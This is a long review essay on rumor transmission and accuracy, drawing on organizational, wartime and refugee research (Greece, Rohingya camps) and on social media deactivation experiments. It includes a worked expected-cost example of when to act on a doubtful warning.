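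In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia tried to work out the order of events behind rumors by surveying senior communications executives who had dealt with them. They found that uncertainty made people anxious partly by reducing their sense of control, and that a subject's importance affected rumor activity through anxiety. A very important subject may therefore produce few rumors when people feel calm about the outcome.

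In *Rumors during organizational change*, Bordia and DiFonzo surveyed employees four times in a division of a manufacturing company that cut half its jobs. They calculated the share of rumors heard in the past month that each employee passed on. More anxious and more uncertain employees passed on a larger share in all four surveys. Talking about rumors apparently brought little relief, since employees who had heard more of them at the first survey were more anxious and uncertain at the second.

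Employees who trusted management spread rumors when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. The finding comes from only one company, but it suggests that officials who answer every question may still fail to stop rumors among people who no longer trust them.

The evidence that anxiety makes people spread rumors is weaker than its prominence in the theory suggests. Pezzo and Beckstead's *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* reports that studies have usually found people spread a rumor more when the rumor itself makes them anxious. The effects of believing the rumor and of being anxious about the situation in general have been less consistent. Few studies exist, and many took place in only moderately frightening situations, so they may not predict well how people behave during a war or an epidemic.

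DiFonzo reports that people more readily accept a rumor that agrees with their attitudes, comes from a credible source or reaches them repeatedly. One Wall Street stockbroker at first doubted a false rumor about the death of a White House aide but found it more credible simply after hearing it several times. Repetition is a poor reason to believe a claim if every speaker got it from the same person, and listeners often can't tell whether this has happened.

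### Rumor as a way of solving problems together

In the most familiar experiments on rumor, a researcher shows one person a picture or gives them a message, that person describes it to a second, the second tells a third, and so on. Allport and Postman found that accounts became shorter, kept only a few details and drifted toward what the tellers already expected. Other researchers repeated the experiments with much the same results. If real rumors worked this way, people at the end of a long chain, as offline people often are, would get the least accurate information.

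Shibutani thought the experiments left out most of what people do with rumors. In ordinary life a listener can ask questions, compare several accounts and go to see for themselves. He saw a rumor as a group's attempt to solve a problem when the demand for news exceeds the supply. People pool what they have seen, interpret it based on what they take for granted, and drop details that don't fit, usually settling on the version they find most plausible.

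People can misjudge an unverified claim when they rely on how plausible it seems. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. Stories about French irregular fighters in 1870 made it seem plausible to them that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers concealed machine guns, but neither was true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, describe explanations that circulated in the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. One was that the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of gasoline over the city. Another was that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles, which was correct even though it seemed unlikely.

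Some rumors become more accurate as they spread. The sociologist Theodore Caplow found this among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War. Soldiers could ask their officers about rumors, and dropped details that officials denied. News also traveled along a few regular paths, and people who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them.

DiFonzo and Bordia's work helps explain why those rumors improved. The soldiers wanted the facts because their lives depended on them, and they had somebody to ask. Discussion also helped in one laboratory study, where messages stayed more accurate when teller and listener could talk them over than when the listener could only listen. Someone looking for facts is also more likely to add a warning such as "I'm not sure about this" or to ask whether the listener has heard the same thing, which helps the next person judge how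 much weight to give the claim.

Rumors tend to become less accurate when people want something other than the truth, such as to win approval or disparage a rival group. In one prison, inmates circulated rumors about who was informing on the others until they reached a consensus, and then demanded that everyone accept it. Rumors also tend to stay within close-knit groups of friends, relatives or colleagues, where members may hear the same claim from five people and treat each repetition as separate confirmation.

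It is hard to say how often rumors are true. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, a press release about a book by DiFonzo and Bordia, reports 95 percent accuracy for most workplace rumors. It is unclear whether this means that 95 percent of the rumors were true or that most were true in nearly every detail. The figure is based on rumors that employees and public relations professionals recalled from their own experience, and they may have remembered the accurate ones better. More importantly, it applies to organizations with an established grapevine, whereas DiFonzo writes that rumors after natural disasters tend to be false.

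Shibutani attributed the difference to excitement. When people are only mildly excited, they use their usual contacts and judge reports critically. In a catastrophe they listen to anyone, and rumors come to match the prevailing mood. In 1955, a week after severe floods, residents fled Port Jervis, New York, because of a rumor that a dam was about to break. Most turned first to friends and relatives, but some shouted warnings to anyone within range. Residents also had very little time to check the rumor, so even calm people would have found it hard to be accurate.

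For people without internet access, how many people a claim passes through may matter less than whether any of them can check it. The woman waiting for a vaccination date wants the truth as much as the soldiers did, but the nurse is a long walk away. A phone call to the clinic would let her check the date, much as the soldiers could check what they heard. Some aid organizations run rumor-checking services for the same purpose.

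Checking a rumor helps only if people believe the answer. Shibutani thought that official denials usually fail because people have already found the rumor plausible. DiFonzo reports that denials generally reduce belief in a rumor, especially if they come from a source people consider honest and well informed. They probably disagree because Shibutani wrote about governments and wartime censorship, while DiFonzo drew largely on experiments and companies. Refusing to comment is less effective than a denial. In one experiment, a "no comment" about a food manufacturer left people as uncertain and suspicious as the rumor alone had. Public relations officers also recommended explaining how a decision will be made, which officials can do before they have a decision to announce.

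### Surveys and interviews in war zones

People in a war zone may never find out whether a rumor was true, and several armed groups may be lying to them. Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017), in *Rumor Has It*, surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines affected by insurgencies to find out who believes rumors. Belief varied widely. People were more likely to believe a rumor if it fitted their worldview, if they felt threatened, or if they had heard it before. Greenhill and Oppenheim found no evidence that education, income, age or gender made a difference.

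The result for education conflicts with the idea that schooling protects people from rumors. But it fits the research on the knowledge gap, where education made no clear difference on politically contested topics, since rumors about an insurgency are nearly always contested. Schooling may help someone learn when children need a measles vaccine without helping them judge which side burned down a village.

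A survey like this cannot establish cause and effect. People who believe a rumor may be more likely to remember having heard it, which would make prior exposure seem more influential than it is. Greenhill and Oppenheim also found that people who were more receptive to rumors more often saw the conflict as impossible to resolve. They suggest that rumors can hinder peace, but people who have already lost hope may find grim rumors more convincing. The survey found no effect of education, but it could have missed a small one.

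In more than 200 interviews for Schon's *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (2020), Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey said they judged rumors by some combination of relying on their own judgment, considering the source, and talking the claim over with others. They tried hard but usually couldn't separate evidence from the competing stories that political and military leaders told about the war. For example, a report of a massacre might be accurate, invented, or right about the deaths but wrong about the killers.

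Schon nevertheless found that leaders were limited in what propaganda they could spread because people checked claims. The interviews with refugees support Shibutani's account of how people deal with rumors but give less reason for confidence in the results. They leave out everyone who stayed in Syria or died there, including people who misjudged a warning. The refugees may have been better than average at judging rumors, or just luckier.

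Being close to events seems to help people judge claims about them. Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher argued in *Seeing is disbelieving* (2021) that people near the fighting are better able to see through lies about it. In *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq*, a chapter of the book *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024), Silverman used a nationwide survey of Iraqis about the US-led coalition's air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIL). It asked what they believed about the strikes and whether they had lived in ISIL territory, where the vast majority of the strikes took place.

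False beliefs about the campaign were widespread, including that the coalition was targeting militias led by Shia Arabs, which were also fighting ISIL, and that the strikes helped ISIL strategically. People's politics and sources of information influenced whether they believed such claims, but Iraqis who had lived under ISIL or near the strikes were much less likely to hold false beliefs. Silverman attributes this partly to direct experience and partly to having "skin in the game" (*Understanding the Appeal and Limits of Misinformation in War*, 2024), since people who could die in the next strike have a strong reason to learn what the planes are targeting.

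People were not randomly assigned to live under ISIL, so other differences between them may explain some of the effect. Most of the territory ISIL held was Sunni Arab, and Sunni residents probably had less reason to believe a story in which Shia militias were the victims. But two different measures of exposure show effects in the same direction, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to politics.

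The Iraqi result gives some support to the argument that local knowledge can protect people from errors that circulate elsewhere. But the protection came from seeing the events, and the survey doesn't show that being offline helped. This protection should also apply mainly to things people can observe. A resident may be able to see whether a bomb hit a weapons store or a market, but someone living beside a border can't see whether a government plans to open it, a question that troubled refugees in Greek camps.

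### When it is reasonable to act on a doubtful rumor

People often have to act before they can find out whether a rumor is true. Bordia and DiFonzo note that people may then take a "better safe than sorry" approach and act on a rumor they don't believe. This can be rational, depending on how much harm would come from acting on a false rumor compared with ignoring a true one.

Suppose a passing driver tells a family that an armed group will attack their village that night. The phones are down and nobody can confirm the warning. The family could err by leaving when it is false or by staying when it is true. Assume that leaving would mean a loss of 10 units, including transport, lost work and perhaps stolen belongings, and that staying through an attack would mean a loss of 200.

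| | The warning is true | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| The family leaves | 10 | 10 |
| The family stays | 200 | 0 |

Leaving needlessly costs the family 10 more than staying. Staying when the attack is real costs them 190 more than leaving. If p is the probability that the warning is true, leaving has the lower expected cost when

p × 190 > (1 − p) × 10

which simplifies to p > 10/200, or 5 percent. The family should leave even if they think there is a 90 percent chance that the driver is wrong. In general, the threshold is the cost of a needless departure divided by the sum of the costs of both mistakes.

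Now suppose the only road crosses a minefield, so leaving does 100 units of harm whether or not the attack comes. Each mistake then does 100 units of harm, so the threshold for leaving rises to 50 percent. The warning is as credible as before, but the family needs much stronger evidence to act on it.

They can estimate p from how often attacks happen and how reliable such warnings are. Say that attacks come on 2 percent of nights like this one, and that drivers bring a warning before half of all attacks and on 5 percent of the other nights. The probability that this warning is true is

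(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

When a warning has a 17 percent chance of being true, the family should leave if the road is safe and stay if it is mined. About five in six such warnings will be false, so a family that always leaves by a safe road will usually feel foolish afterward. But each departure means a loss of 10, while staying would mean an average loss of 34 (0.17 × 200).

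A second warning, from a shepherd, should change the family's estimate only if it adds evidence to the driver's. If the shepherd has separately seen signs of an attack and is as reliable as the driver, the probability of an attack rises to 67 percent, which justifies taking even the mined road. If the shepherd is repeating what the driver said, the probability should stay at 17 percent. The tendency to believe repeated claims is dangerous here because a family that treats the repeated warning as independent would cross a minefield on weak evidence. They can reduce this risk by asking the shepherd, "How do you know?"

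The family also has to consider who might gain from a false warning. If looters spread false warnings to empty the houses, and this raises the share of quiet nights with a false warning from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of an attack after a warning drops to about 4 percent. That is below the lower threshold, so the family should stay.

The family has options between leaving and staying. They could pack, send the children to relatives or have someone watch the road from a hill. Checking the claim is worthwhile if the answer could change their decision and would arrive while they can still get away. According to Shibutani, many people in disasters wait for better news until the last possible moment. Waiting is sensible when the danger approaches slowly and visibly, but much riskier when the road may close without notice.

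This calculation is a great simplification, since a lost harvest and a lost child can't be measured on the same scale, and a frightened family has only a rough idea of the probabilities. But it shows why neighbors may respond differently to the same warning. A household with a truck and savings might lose 5 units by leaving, so it should leave if the chance of an attack is above 2.5 percent. A household that would have to abandon its only harvest might lose 40, which raises the threshold to 20 percent. If both put the chance of an attack at 17 percent, only the first should leave. An observer who saw only who left would think the richer household more credulous, even though both had judged the rumor equally likely to be true.

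## Rumors among refugees in Greece and Bangladesh

Refugees face many such decisions, including whether to register with an unfamiliar office, pay a smuggler or wait at a closed border. In Greece in 2016, many refugees had smartphones and used Facebook. In 2019 and 2020, Bangladesh's government restricted mobile internet in camps housing close to a million Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people who had fled persecution in Myanmar. If lack of internet access were the main reason people believe false rumors, the refugees in Greece should have had far less trouble with them than the Rohingya.

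### Asylum registration in Greece

More than 830,000 people crossed the Mediterranean to Greece in 2015, and fewer than 5 percent of them applied for asylum there. The others gave up the housing, food and health care that European law promises applicants, and risked arrest and deportation. *Refugees Misdirected* (Carlson, Jakli and Linos, 2018) argues that poor information was an important reason so few applied. In the paper's account, refugees came to distrust Greek officials and aid organizations and turned to smugglers, whom they found easier to believe. A companion article by the same researchers, *Rumors and Refugees*, argues that governments create information vacuums that make a crisis harder to manage.

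Melissa Carlson did the fieldwork in June 2016. She interviewed four government officials and 21 aid workers. She also volunteered as an Arabic translator in an informal camp at the port of Piraeus, in the military-run Scaramangas camp and in the Moria detention center on the island of Lesbos, where she talked with more than 80 refugees.

The evidence about rumors came from Internews, a nonprofit that supports local media. Its staff asked refugees in the camps what they had heard and collected questions through Facebook pages in Arabic and Farsi. From January 2016, its website, News that Moves, published five rumors a week with corrections.

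On March 9, 2016, Macedonia (now North Macedonia) closed its border with Greece, which shut the main land route to northern Europe. Nine days later, an agreement between the European Union and Turkey made onward travel even harder. Until then, the newsletters had carried hardly any rumors about applying for asylum in Greece and more about other countries, such as one that Germany had deported an Afghan who showed his passport. After March, rumors about the Greek procedure multiplied. Allport and Postman's formula would predict this increase, since Greek rules had become important to people who had expected to leave within weeks.

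The newsletters are weak evidence of a trend, however. The eighth issue appeared on March 4, so they include only about 40 rumors from before the border closed. Internews also published only rumors it could answer fully, considered how politically sensitive they were, and coordinated with the Greek government and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. Rumors about smuggling routes or official misconduct may therefore have been more common than the newsletters suggest.

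Carlson and her coauthors attribute the rumors to rapid policy changes, officials withholding information, and uneven enforcement. Registration involved all three. On arrival, people received a *kharti*, a temporary residence permit that let them travel through Greece and continue north. It lasted six months for Syrians but only one month for Afghans. Once the border closed, many Afghans had a permit that was about to expire and no legal way onward.

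Asylum seekers first had to pre-register by stating that they intended to apply and whether they preferred to stay in Greece or move to another EU country. The authorities took pre-registrations over Skype, on a line that was open for only a few hours a week, and thousands of people called at once. Officials then sent mobile units to register people in person. They gave out wristbands showing a date and time in the following week, and about 20,000 of the 60,000 asylum seekers in the country registered this way. Pakistanis still had to use Skype, and 1,500 Pakistani men gathered at Scaramangas to demand registration in person. The authorities ended in-person registration, citing security, and reopened the Skype line in mid-August, so instructions from April were out of date in June but correct again by late August.

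Many people did not know whether the date on their wristband was for pre-registration or their first asylum appointment. According to one rumor, people with wristbands could get asylum only in Greece. The confusion mattered because pre-registration was not an asylum application, and some of the rights people expected from it began only after the first appointment.

Officials also withheld information. They did not announce where the mobile unit would go next because they feared crowds would follow it. Friends or relatives of several refugees in Scaramangas heard a rumor that the unit was at another camp, Eleonas, and went there and registered. People who waited for an official announcement missed the chance to register there. According to Carlson and colleagues, officials also refused to give people the date of their first appointment, which was at least five months away, in case they protested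 or left with smugglers. Officials told volunteers to say they did not know how long the process would take, although it usually took six months to a year.

Officials had a reason for some of this secrecy, because a crowd of thousands at a small camp could have been dangerous. But the secrecy gave refugees good reason to doubt what officials told them.

Enforcement varied too. The authorities often processed Syrians first because they had the clearest grounds for relocation. Greek law entitled refugees to free lawyers for appeals, but the government did not provide them. A legal-aid worker reported that European asylum officials on the islands recognized people as vulnerable only if the problem was visible, which excluded many survivors of rape and torture. Refugees saw the outcomes but not the reasons, and suspected discrimination. Afghans complained that Syrians got faster decisions and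 pushed them out of food lines. Syrians in Moria believed that only Afghans and Pakistanis could live in the secure family quarters, although most of the families there were Syrian.

By then, refugees could be suspicious even of improvements. After the government introduced free Wi-Fi in the formal camps, a rumor spread that the signal was weak on purpose to keep people from contacting the outside world.

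### Smugglers and the closed border

Smugglers gave definite answers. For 3,000 to 5,000 euros, a client could get a fake passport and a plane ticket, sometimes with a haircut and new clothes to look more European. On some sea crossings, the client could leave the fare with a relative in Turkey, who paid the smuggler only after hearing that the client had arrived safely. This gave the smuggler a reason to be realistic about the crossing, and refugees some reason to trust him. Officials could not offer a similar guarantee about an asylum interview.

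But the guarantee covered only the journey, so a smuggler lost nothing if the authorities at the destination refused a client asylum. Refugees therefore had much less reason to trust smugglers about the law than about the journey. One rumor in 2016 was that France would accept Syrians who got there with a smuggler and showed their protection cards. Smugglers could also invent an answer or leave out bad news. Some had been migrants themselves and spoke their clients' language, which made them more persuasive whether or not they were right.

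The most consequential rumor was probably that the northern border would soon reopen. More than 8,000 people stayed in very poor conditions at Idomeni, an informal camp beside the crossing, where smugglers and volunteers told them they would soon be able to continue. The Greek authorities cleared the camp in May 2016, less than three months after the border closed, so Carlson's team cannot be right that people remained there for over six months after the closure.

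Greek and European authorities tried to give people at Idomeni concrete information, and many stayed anyway, so a lack of official information does not fully explain the rumor there. Those who stayed may have distrusted the authorities, or hoped too strongly to accept that the route was closed. Greek officials also could not promise that another country would never reverse its decision.

Some people may have stayed at Idomeni even though they thought the rumor was probably false, because they did not want to give up their place near the border. Suppose that being at the crossing when it opened was worth 100 units to a family, and that another month at Idomeni was 10 units worse than a month in a formal camp. Waiting would make sense if the family put the chance of an opening that month above 10 percent.

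### What the Greek evidence can support

Internet access did not protect refugees in Greece from false rumors. People with phones could read that the border was closed or that the Skype line existed, but they could not look up an appointment date that officials refused to disclose. Smugglers' claims also spread by phone and on Facebook as easily as corrections did.

Connection may still have helped these refugees. The study has no comparison group of refugees without phones, who might have been worse informed. When the authorities cleared Idomeni, Internews staff had no access to the site but learned through social media where the buses were going and what the new camps were like. *Mapping Refugee Media Journeys* (Gillespie et al., 2016) describes the smartphone as essential on the way to Europe because refugees depended on it for news, maps and contact with others.

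The low rate of asylum applications is weaker evidence of misinformation than it first appears. In 2015 people could still travel north by land, and many wanted to live in Germany or Sweden. The European Union did not set up its plan to relocate asylum seekers from Greece until September of that year. A fully informed Syrian who wanted to join a brother in Germany might well have gone straight there. The registration problems that Carlson recorded came later, so they can't explain why so few people applied in 2015.

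The fieldwork has limits, which the article partly acknowledges. Carlson spoke mainly with Arabic-speaking Syrians and Iraqis, and much of what the study reports about Afghans and Pakistanis came from aid workers and volunteers. Nine of her formal interviewees worked on communication with refugees and may have been especially likely to see communication as the problem. The article's claim that trust was "highly correlated" with getting clear answers is based on conversations in Scaramangas, not a statistical measure. Interviews like these can show how a rumor arose and why people found it credible, but not how many people believed it, how many would have applied for asylum with better information, or whether refugees in another country would have reacted the same way.

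A study from Lebanon supports part of the explanation. For *How do refugees navigate the UNHCR's bureaucracy?* (2021), Ozkul and Jarrous did fieldwork there in 2019 and found that refugees seeking aid or resettlement experienced UNHCR as a "black box". Refugees had to give detailed personal information in interviews and home inspections but received only generic replies, so they compared cases and tried to work out the rules together. Ozkul and Jarrous regard this as a source of rumors. Lebanon had a different bureaucracy and no recently closed route to northern Europe, so the similarity makes it less likely that the Greek pattern was specific to the events of 2016.

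### What refugees can check by phone

For *Syrian refugees and information precarity* (2017), Wall, Campbell and Janbek held ten focus groups in Jordan's Zaatari camp in December 2013 and June 2014. They define information precarity as insecure, unstable and undependable access to news and personal information, which may put people in danger. They found five forms of it in the camp: limited access to phones, networks and knowledgeable people; irrelevant or dangerous information; lack of control over how outsiders portray refugees; surveillance by the Syrian state; and separation from the relatives who would normally help.

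Refugees in Zaatari often checked the news by calling home. One man heard by phone that two relatives had been killed. A few hours later his brother confirmed the deaths but gave a different location from the one reported on satellite television. Others called to ask whether their villages had been bombed, which international news rarely covered. Several distrusted Facebook, and one said people there were just making things up. A call home let them consider who was speaking and talk the claim over, as Syrians also described doing in *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones*.

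Phones were common in the camp, but not everyone could make such calls. People stood on a small dirt hill to get a signal, and one woman said a relative in Syria sometimes needed three hours to get a line. Young unmarried women typically did not use phones to communicate. Some older women relied on sons or grandsons to call for them, and women picked up news in the market by listening to strangers and shop televisions. These women's experience is close to that of offline people elsewhere.

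Fear of surveillance also limited what callers could learn. Refugees believed that the Syrian government monitored calls and punished the people who received them, so families used code. "Heavy rain" in a town could mean bombing. Callers also avoided names and exact locations, which would have helped them check the details.

A relative in Syria could confirm a bombing but couldn't tell refugees in Zaatari who qualified for aid there. Refugees complained that nobody explained clearly how the camp worked or how to get its resources. Wall and colleagues recruited participants with UNHCR's help, partly through a women's center, so even people in contact with aid programs had these complaints. This fits the view that connection helps most with facts that someone can observe and is willing to share, and much less with decisions that an institution keeps to itself.

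Refugees do not seem to reject official information online as such. Siegel, Wolff and Weinstein (2024), in *How Do Refugees Use Social Media*, analyzed 143,201 posts from 2013 to 2018 on public Arabic-language Facebook pages for Syrian refugees. About 92 percent linked to unofficial sources, which were migration websites or pages with no known affiliation. Yet posts that linked to governments, aid groups or international organizations received more likes, comments, shares and other reactions on average than unofficial posts, whatever the topic.

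That advantage appeared only in 2016. Until 2015, official sources said relatively little about asylum procedures, travel, smuggling and other subjects that refugees cared about most. Two aid organizations then launched Refugee.Info, and the European Union funded another website, InfoMigrants. Engagement rose as new official sources covered these subjects, which suggests that many refugees were still willing to use an official source when it answered their questions.

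Engagement is a poor measure of trust, however. An angry comment under a government post counts as engagement, and someone may share a post without believing it. The new services may also have been better at publicizing their posts. Siegel and colleagues found that users responded more to encouraging official and news posts than to discouraging ones, which would be a problem if the accurate answer was that the border was closed. The data exclude private groups and everyone who was not on Facebook.

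### The internet restriction in the Rohingya camps

Rohingya refugees in the camps of Cox's Bazar, a district in southeastern Bangladesh, lost most of their connection in September 2019. The government imposed the restriction after an attempt to return refugees to Myanmar failed, refugees held a large rally, and a local politician and four refugees were killed, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). On September 1, the telecommunications regulator issued an order against mobile service in the camps, and operators stopped selling SIM cards there and switched off 3G and 4G at night. On September 9, the regulator told them to shut down 3G and 4G altogether (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

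The older 2G network, which can carry calls and text messages, stayed on, but an analyst told the news agency AFP that getting online with it would be almost impossible (The Globe Post, 2019). The refugees therefore lost practical access to the internet but kept some ability to phone people who had it. The restriction was still in place when the coronavirus reached Bangladesh in March 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Internet Ban Risks Rohingya Lives* (2020) warned that the ban was blocking information about symptoms and prevention. In an article published by the OECD, Mahmud reports that the government lifted it only in August 2020, nearly a year after it began.

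Rumors about the virus spread widely in the camps. The April 2020 issue of *What Matters?*, a bulletin for aid organizations from BBC Media Action and Translators without Borders, listed several. One was that everyone who caught the virus would die. Another was that the government would shoot patients sent outside the camps for treatment if there were too many cases, and had already executed two. In a third, a newborn baby in Cox's Bazar told people, before dying, to drink red tea and water in which they had soaked coal from their yard.

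The rumors about patients were the most harmful because they gave people a reason to hide symptoms. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication, summarized research in which people in 15 consultations across nine camps mentioned the claim that health services were killing suspected patients. Almost all of the four volunteers interviewed for the bulletin had heard that people with symptoms were avoiding clinics. PeaceRep (2020), a research consortium, likewise reported that rumors about treatment had led many residents to stay away. None of these reports gives a count of the patients who did. Even people who doubted the rumor might have avoided clinics, since someone with a mild fever had little to gain from a visit and a great deal to lose if guards really did take patients away.

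The shutdown probably contributed to the rumors. Residents interviewed for the bulletin and by PeaceRep had little news they could verify. But the bulletin says that information about the virus usually entered the camps through social media posts and calls to relatives abroad, then spread by word of mouth at tea stalls and markets. The shutdown made it harder for people to read other accounts or find the original source, but the claims still reached them. One man half trusted what he heard because so many people were saying the same thing, though they may all have got it from a few posts.

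During the internet shutdown, the authorities also limited how many aid workers could enter the camps, so refugees had fewer people to ask. The virus was new and frightening, and false cures circulated in well-connected countries too. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate beliefs in the camps were before and after the shutdown, or compared the camps with similar places that kept their internet. It is therefore unclear how much of the false belief among the Rohingya was due to the shutdown.

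### Loudspeakers, volunteers and mosques

With the internet restricted, aid organizations relied heavily on "miking", the local term for announcements through megaphones or speakers mounted on vehicles and at fixed sites. Announcements suited the refugees because Rohingya is mainly a spoken language, and in a February 2020 survey of more than 400 refugees, 62 percent could not read Burmese, English or Bangla. Even with internet access, most people in the camps would have struggled with a written health page.

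BBC Media Action and Translators without Borders interviewed ten residents by phone in May 2020, and nine had received important information from loudspeakers. Cyclone Amphan was approaching at the time, and residents had heard from the loudspeakers that it was coming and how to prepare. One man interviewed for the April bulletin trusted the announcements because he thought officials would have stopped them if they were wrong.

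But the loudspeakers kept telling people to wash their hands, which they already knew to do. They wanted to know how quarantine worked, what happened to patients and whether the rumors about them were true. When staff at gas distribution points began checking temperatures, people feared that anyone with a fever would be sent to an unknown place. The hygiene announcements did not address that fear. During an earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Translators without Borders also found that people grew more distrustful of widely circulated information when their questions went unanswered.

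The residents interviewed in April generally considered medical workers, aid groups and the government officials in charge of each camp reliable. Yet stories were also circulating in the community that the government would kill patients. People may have trusted officials to explain how the virus spread while fearing what the same officials would do to them. Some may also have spoken well of aid groups because aid groups were asking the questions. Eight interviews in April and ten in May are too few to show how common either attitude was.

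Volunteers could answer questions, which loudspeakers could not. About 3,000 refugees and local Bangladeshis were spreading health information, according to Dialogue Earth's *Covid-19 fears worsen in Bangladesh’s Rohingya camps*. With about 860,000 refugees in the camps, that was roughly one volunteer for every 290 people. The United Nations (2020) reported that Rohingya cyclists with loudspeakers also went door to door and had reached about 67,000 people by June 2020. That was around 8 percent of the camp population. These figures don't show what people believed after a visit.

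Many residents also took doubtful claims to an imam or to a *mahji*, a community leader. Pinchin's *Facing COVID-19 in the World's Largest Refugee Camp* described in April 2020 how imams became harder to consult when the mosques closed. Some rumors were religious, including that regular prayer and washing protected Muslims from infection. *Rumours prevail Rohingya camps amid internet shutdown*, by the community outlet Rohingya Vision, reported that the call to prayer sounded all over the camps at midnight one night. Frightened people came out of their shelters to ask what had happened, already assuming that it was the virus.

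### Phone access in the camps by 2026

After the restriction ended in 2020, refugees still had no legal way to get online. *Bangladesh mulls legal SIM access for Rohingyas* (Rahman, 2025) reported that more than 1.2 million Rohingya were living in Bangladesh by August 2025, and that many used Bangladeshi or Myanmar SIM cards illegally. An attempt to issue legal cards stalled in 2023, and the government began handing them out in November 2025. Prothom Alo's *10,000 Rohingyas to receive SIM cards, 100 get them on first day* described a special series of numbers for refugees, whose identities operators verify through UNHCR's registration records. The 10,000 cards planned for the first phase would cover less than 1 percent of the refugees.

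Bangladesh Post's *Rohingyas begin receiving legal SIM cards in Cox’s Bazar* (2025) reported that the first legal SIM cards went to leaders of the United Council of Rohang, which claims to represent refugees. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) mentions what appears to be the same organization under a slightly different name, and notes that many refugees and aid workers questioned whether such groups represented the Rohingya. If the council's leaders pass information to people without phones, some refugees may doubt it.

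Refugees may also hesitate to speak freely on a phone that the authorities can link to them, as the Syrians in Zaatari did. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* describes legal SIM cards as a practical benefit of handling refugees' data jointly with the government. An organizer from the council welcomed the cards, saying that sellers of illegal ones had cheated many people.

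Some refugees do get online. Billah (2026), in *Online gambling traps Rohingya in cycle of debt, crime*, reported in September on the harm internet gambling was doing in the camps. But officials said at the launch that they would eventually deactivate every illegal SIM card, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh distributes SIM cards in Rohingya camps to curb ‘illegal use’*. If they do this before most refugees have a legal SIM card, many people will lose internet access and also phone calls, which remained possible during the restriction of 2019 and 2020.

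## Does losing the internet make beliefs less accurate?

For most shutdowns, and for the restriction in the Rohingya camps, nobody seems to have compared how accurate people's beliefs were before and after. Researchers have studied the question indirectly. Some have paid people to give up a social media service and then tested what they knew. Others have tracked opinion as mobile internet reached new regions, or recorded what people did during shutdowns and blackouts. Philosophers and economists have also built mathematical models in which a group sometimes learns more when its members communicate less.

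### Paying people to give up Facebook

The largest experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. After the election, both groups answered questions about the candidates' positions, which recent events had really happened, and which widely circulated claims were true.

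People who stayed off Facebook for longer knew less news. They scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on questions about recent events, which is nearly a fifth of the 0.54 by which college graduates in the comparison group outscored everyone else. They were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court.

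They seemed to become slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.042 standard deviations. This result missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance, which was strict because they were testing many outcomes. A separate analysis of single questions found less belief in three false claims, including that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, and no change in belief in the true ones. The two effects partly cancelled out in the overall knowledge score, which fell by 0.033, a change that was not statistically significant.

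Few people replaced Facebook with a better source of news. In the comparison group, people who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who gave up Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day on other social media, two more on Instagram and only one more on news apps. They also reported getting less political information from television, radio and news websites, perhaps because Facebook had been showing them material from those outlets.

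*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election. The researchers tested knowledge with 12 headlines, half of them invented. People who had agreed to leave Facebook scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on political news, mainly because they recognized fewer of the true headlines. They were no more or less likely to believe the false ones, and they knew as much as before about sports and entertainment. The researchers combined their results with earlier experiments and estimated that leaving Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations.

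Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that Facebook informs people who don't look for political news but see it because their friends post about it. Offline people also depend on others for news, which they get through conversation. The French researchers had expected education to change the size of the loss but found no robust evidence that it did. They also sent some participants advice on checking information and finding varied sources. This group knew more about politics partway through the experiment, but the advantage was gone ten days later.

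The people someone talks to offline may also matter. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, held around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, in which people who left Facebook knew less news and felt more negative toward other ethnic groups. The experimenters suggested that people on Facebook may have seen members of other groups express contrition, while those who left talked mostly with their own group.

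### Fewer rumors on WhatsApp

WhatsApp resembles word of mouth more than Facebook does. It has no feed that ranks posts, so a claim spreads only when people choose to forward it, often without showing who made it. Giving up the app entirely would also have cut people off from family and work. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked a random selection of more than 700 Brazilian users to turn off automatic downloads of images, audio and video, and not to open any, for three weeks before the 2022 presidential election.

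Participants who did so remembered seeing fewer of the false rumors that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also remembered fewer true headlines, but that drop was considerably smaller. On average, they were no better at judging which stories were true. This can happen because people surveyed about a rumor they have never seen have to judge it by how plausible it seems and what they already think of the politicians in it.

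The average also hid opposite results in two groups. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumors, while people who had rarely received any became worse. It is unclear why the second group got worse, and the result could be partly chance. Comparing subgroups requires many more participants than comparing whole groups, and *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), a set of slides on this research, describes even the full Brazilian sample as too small to detect modest effects.

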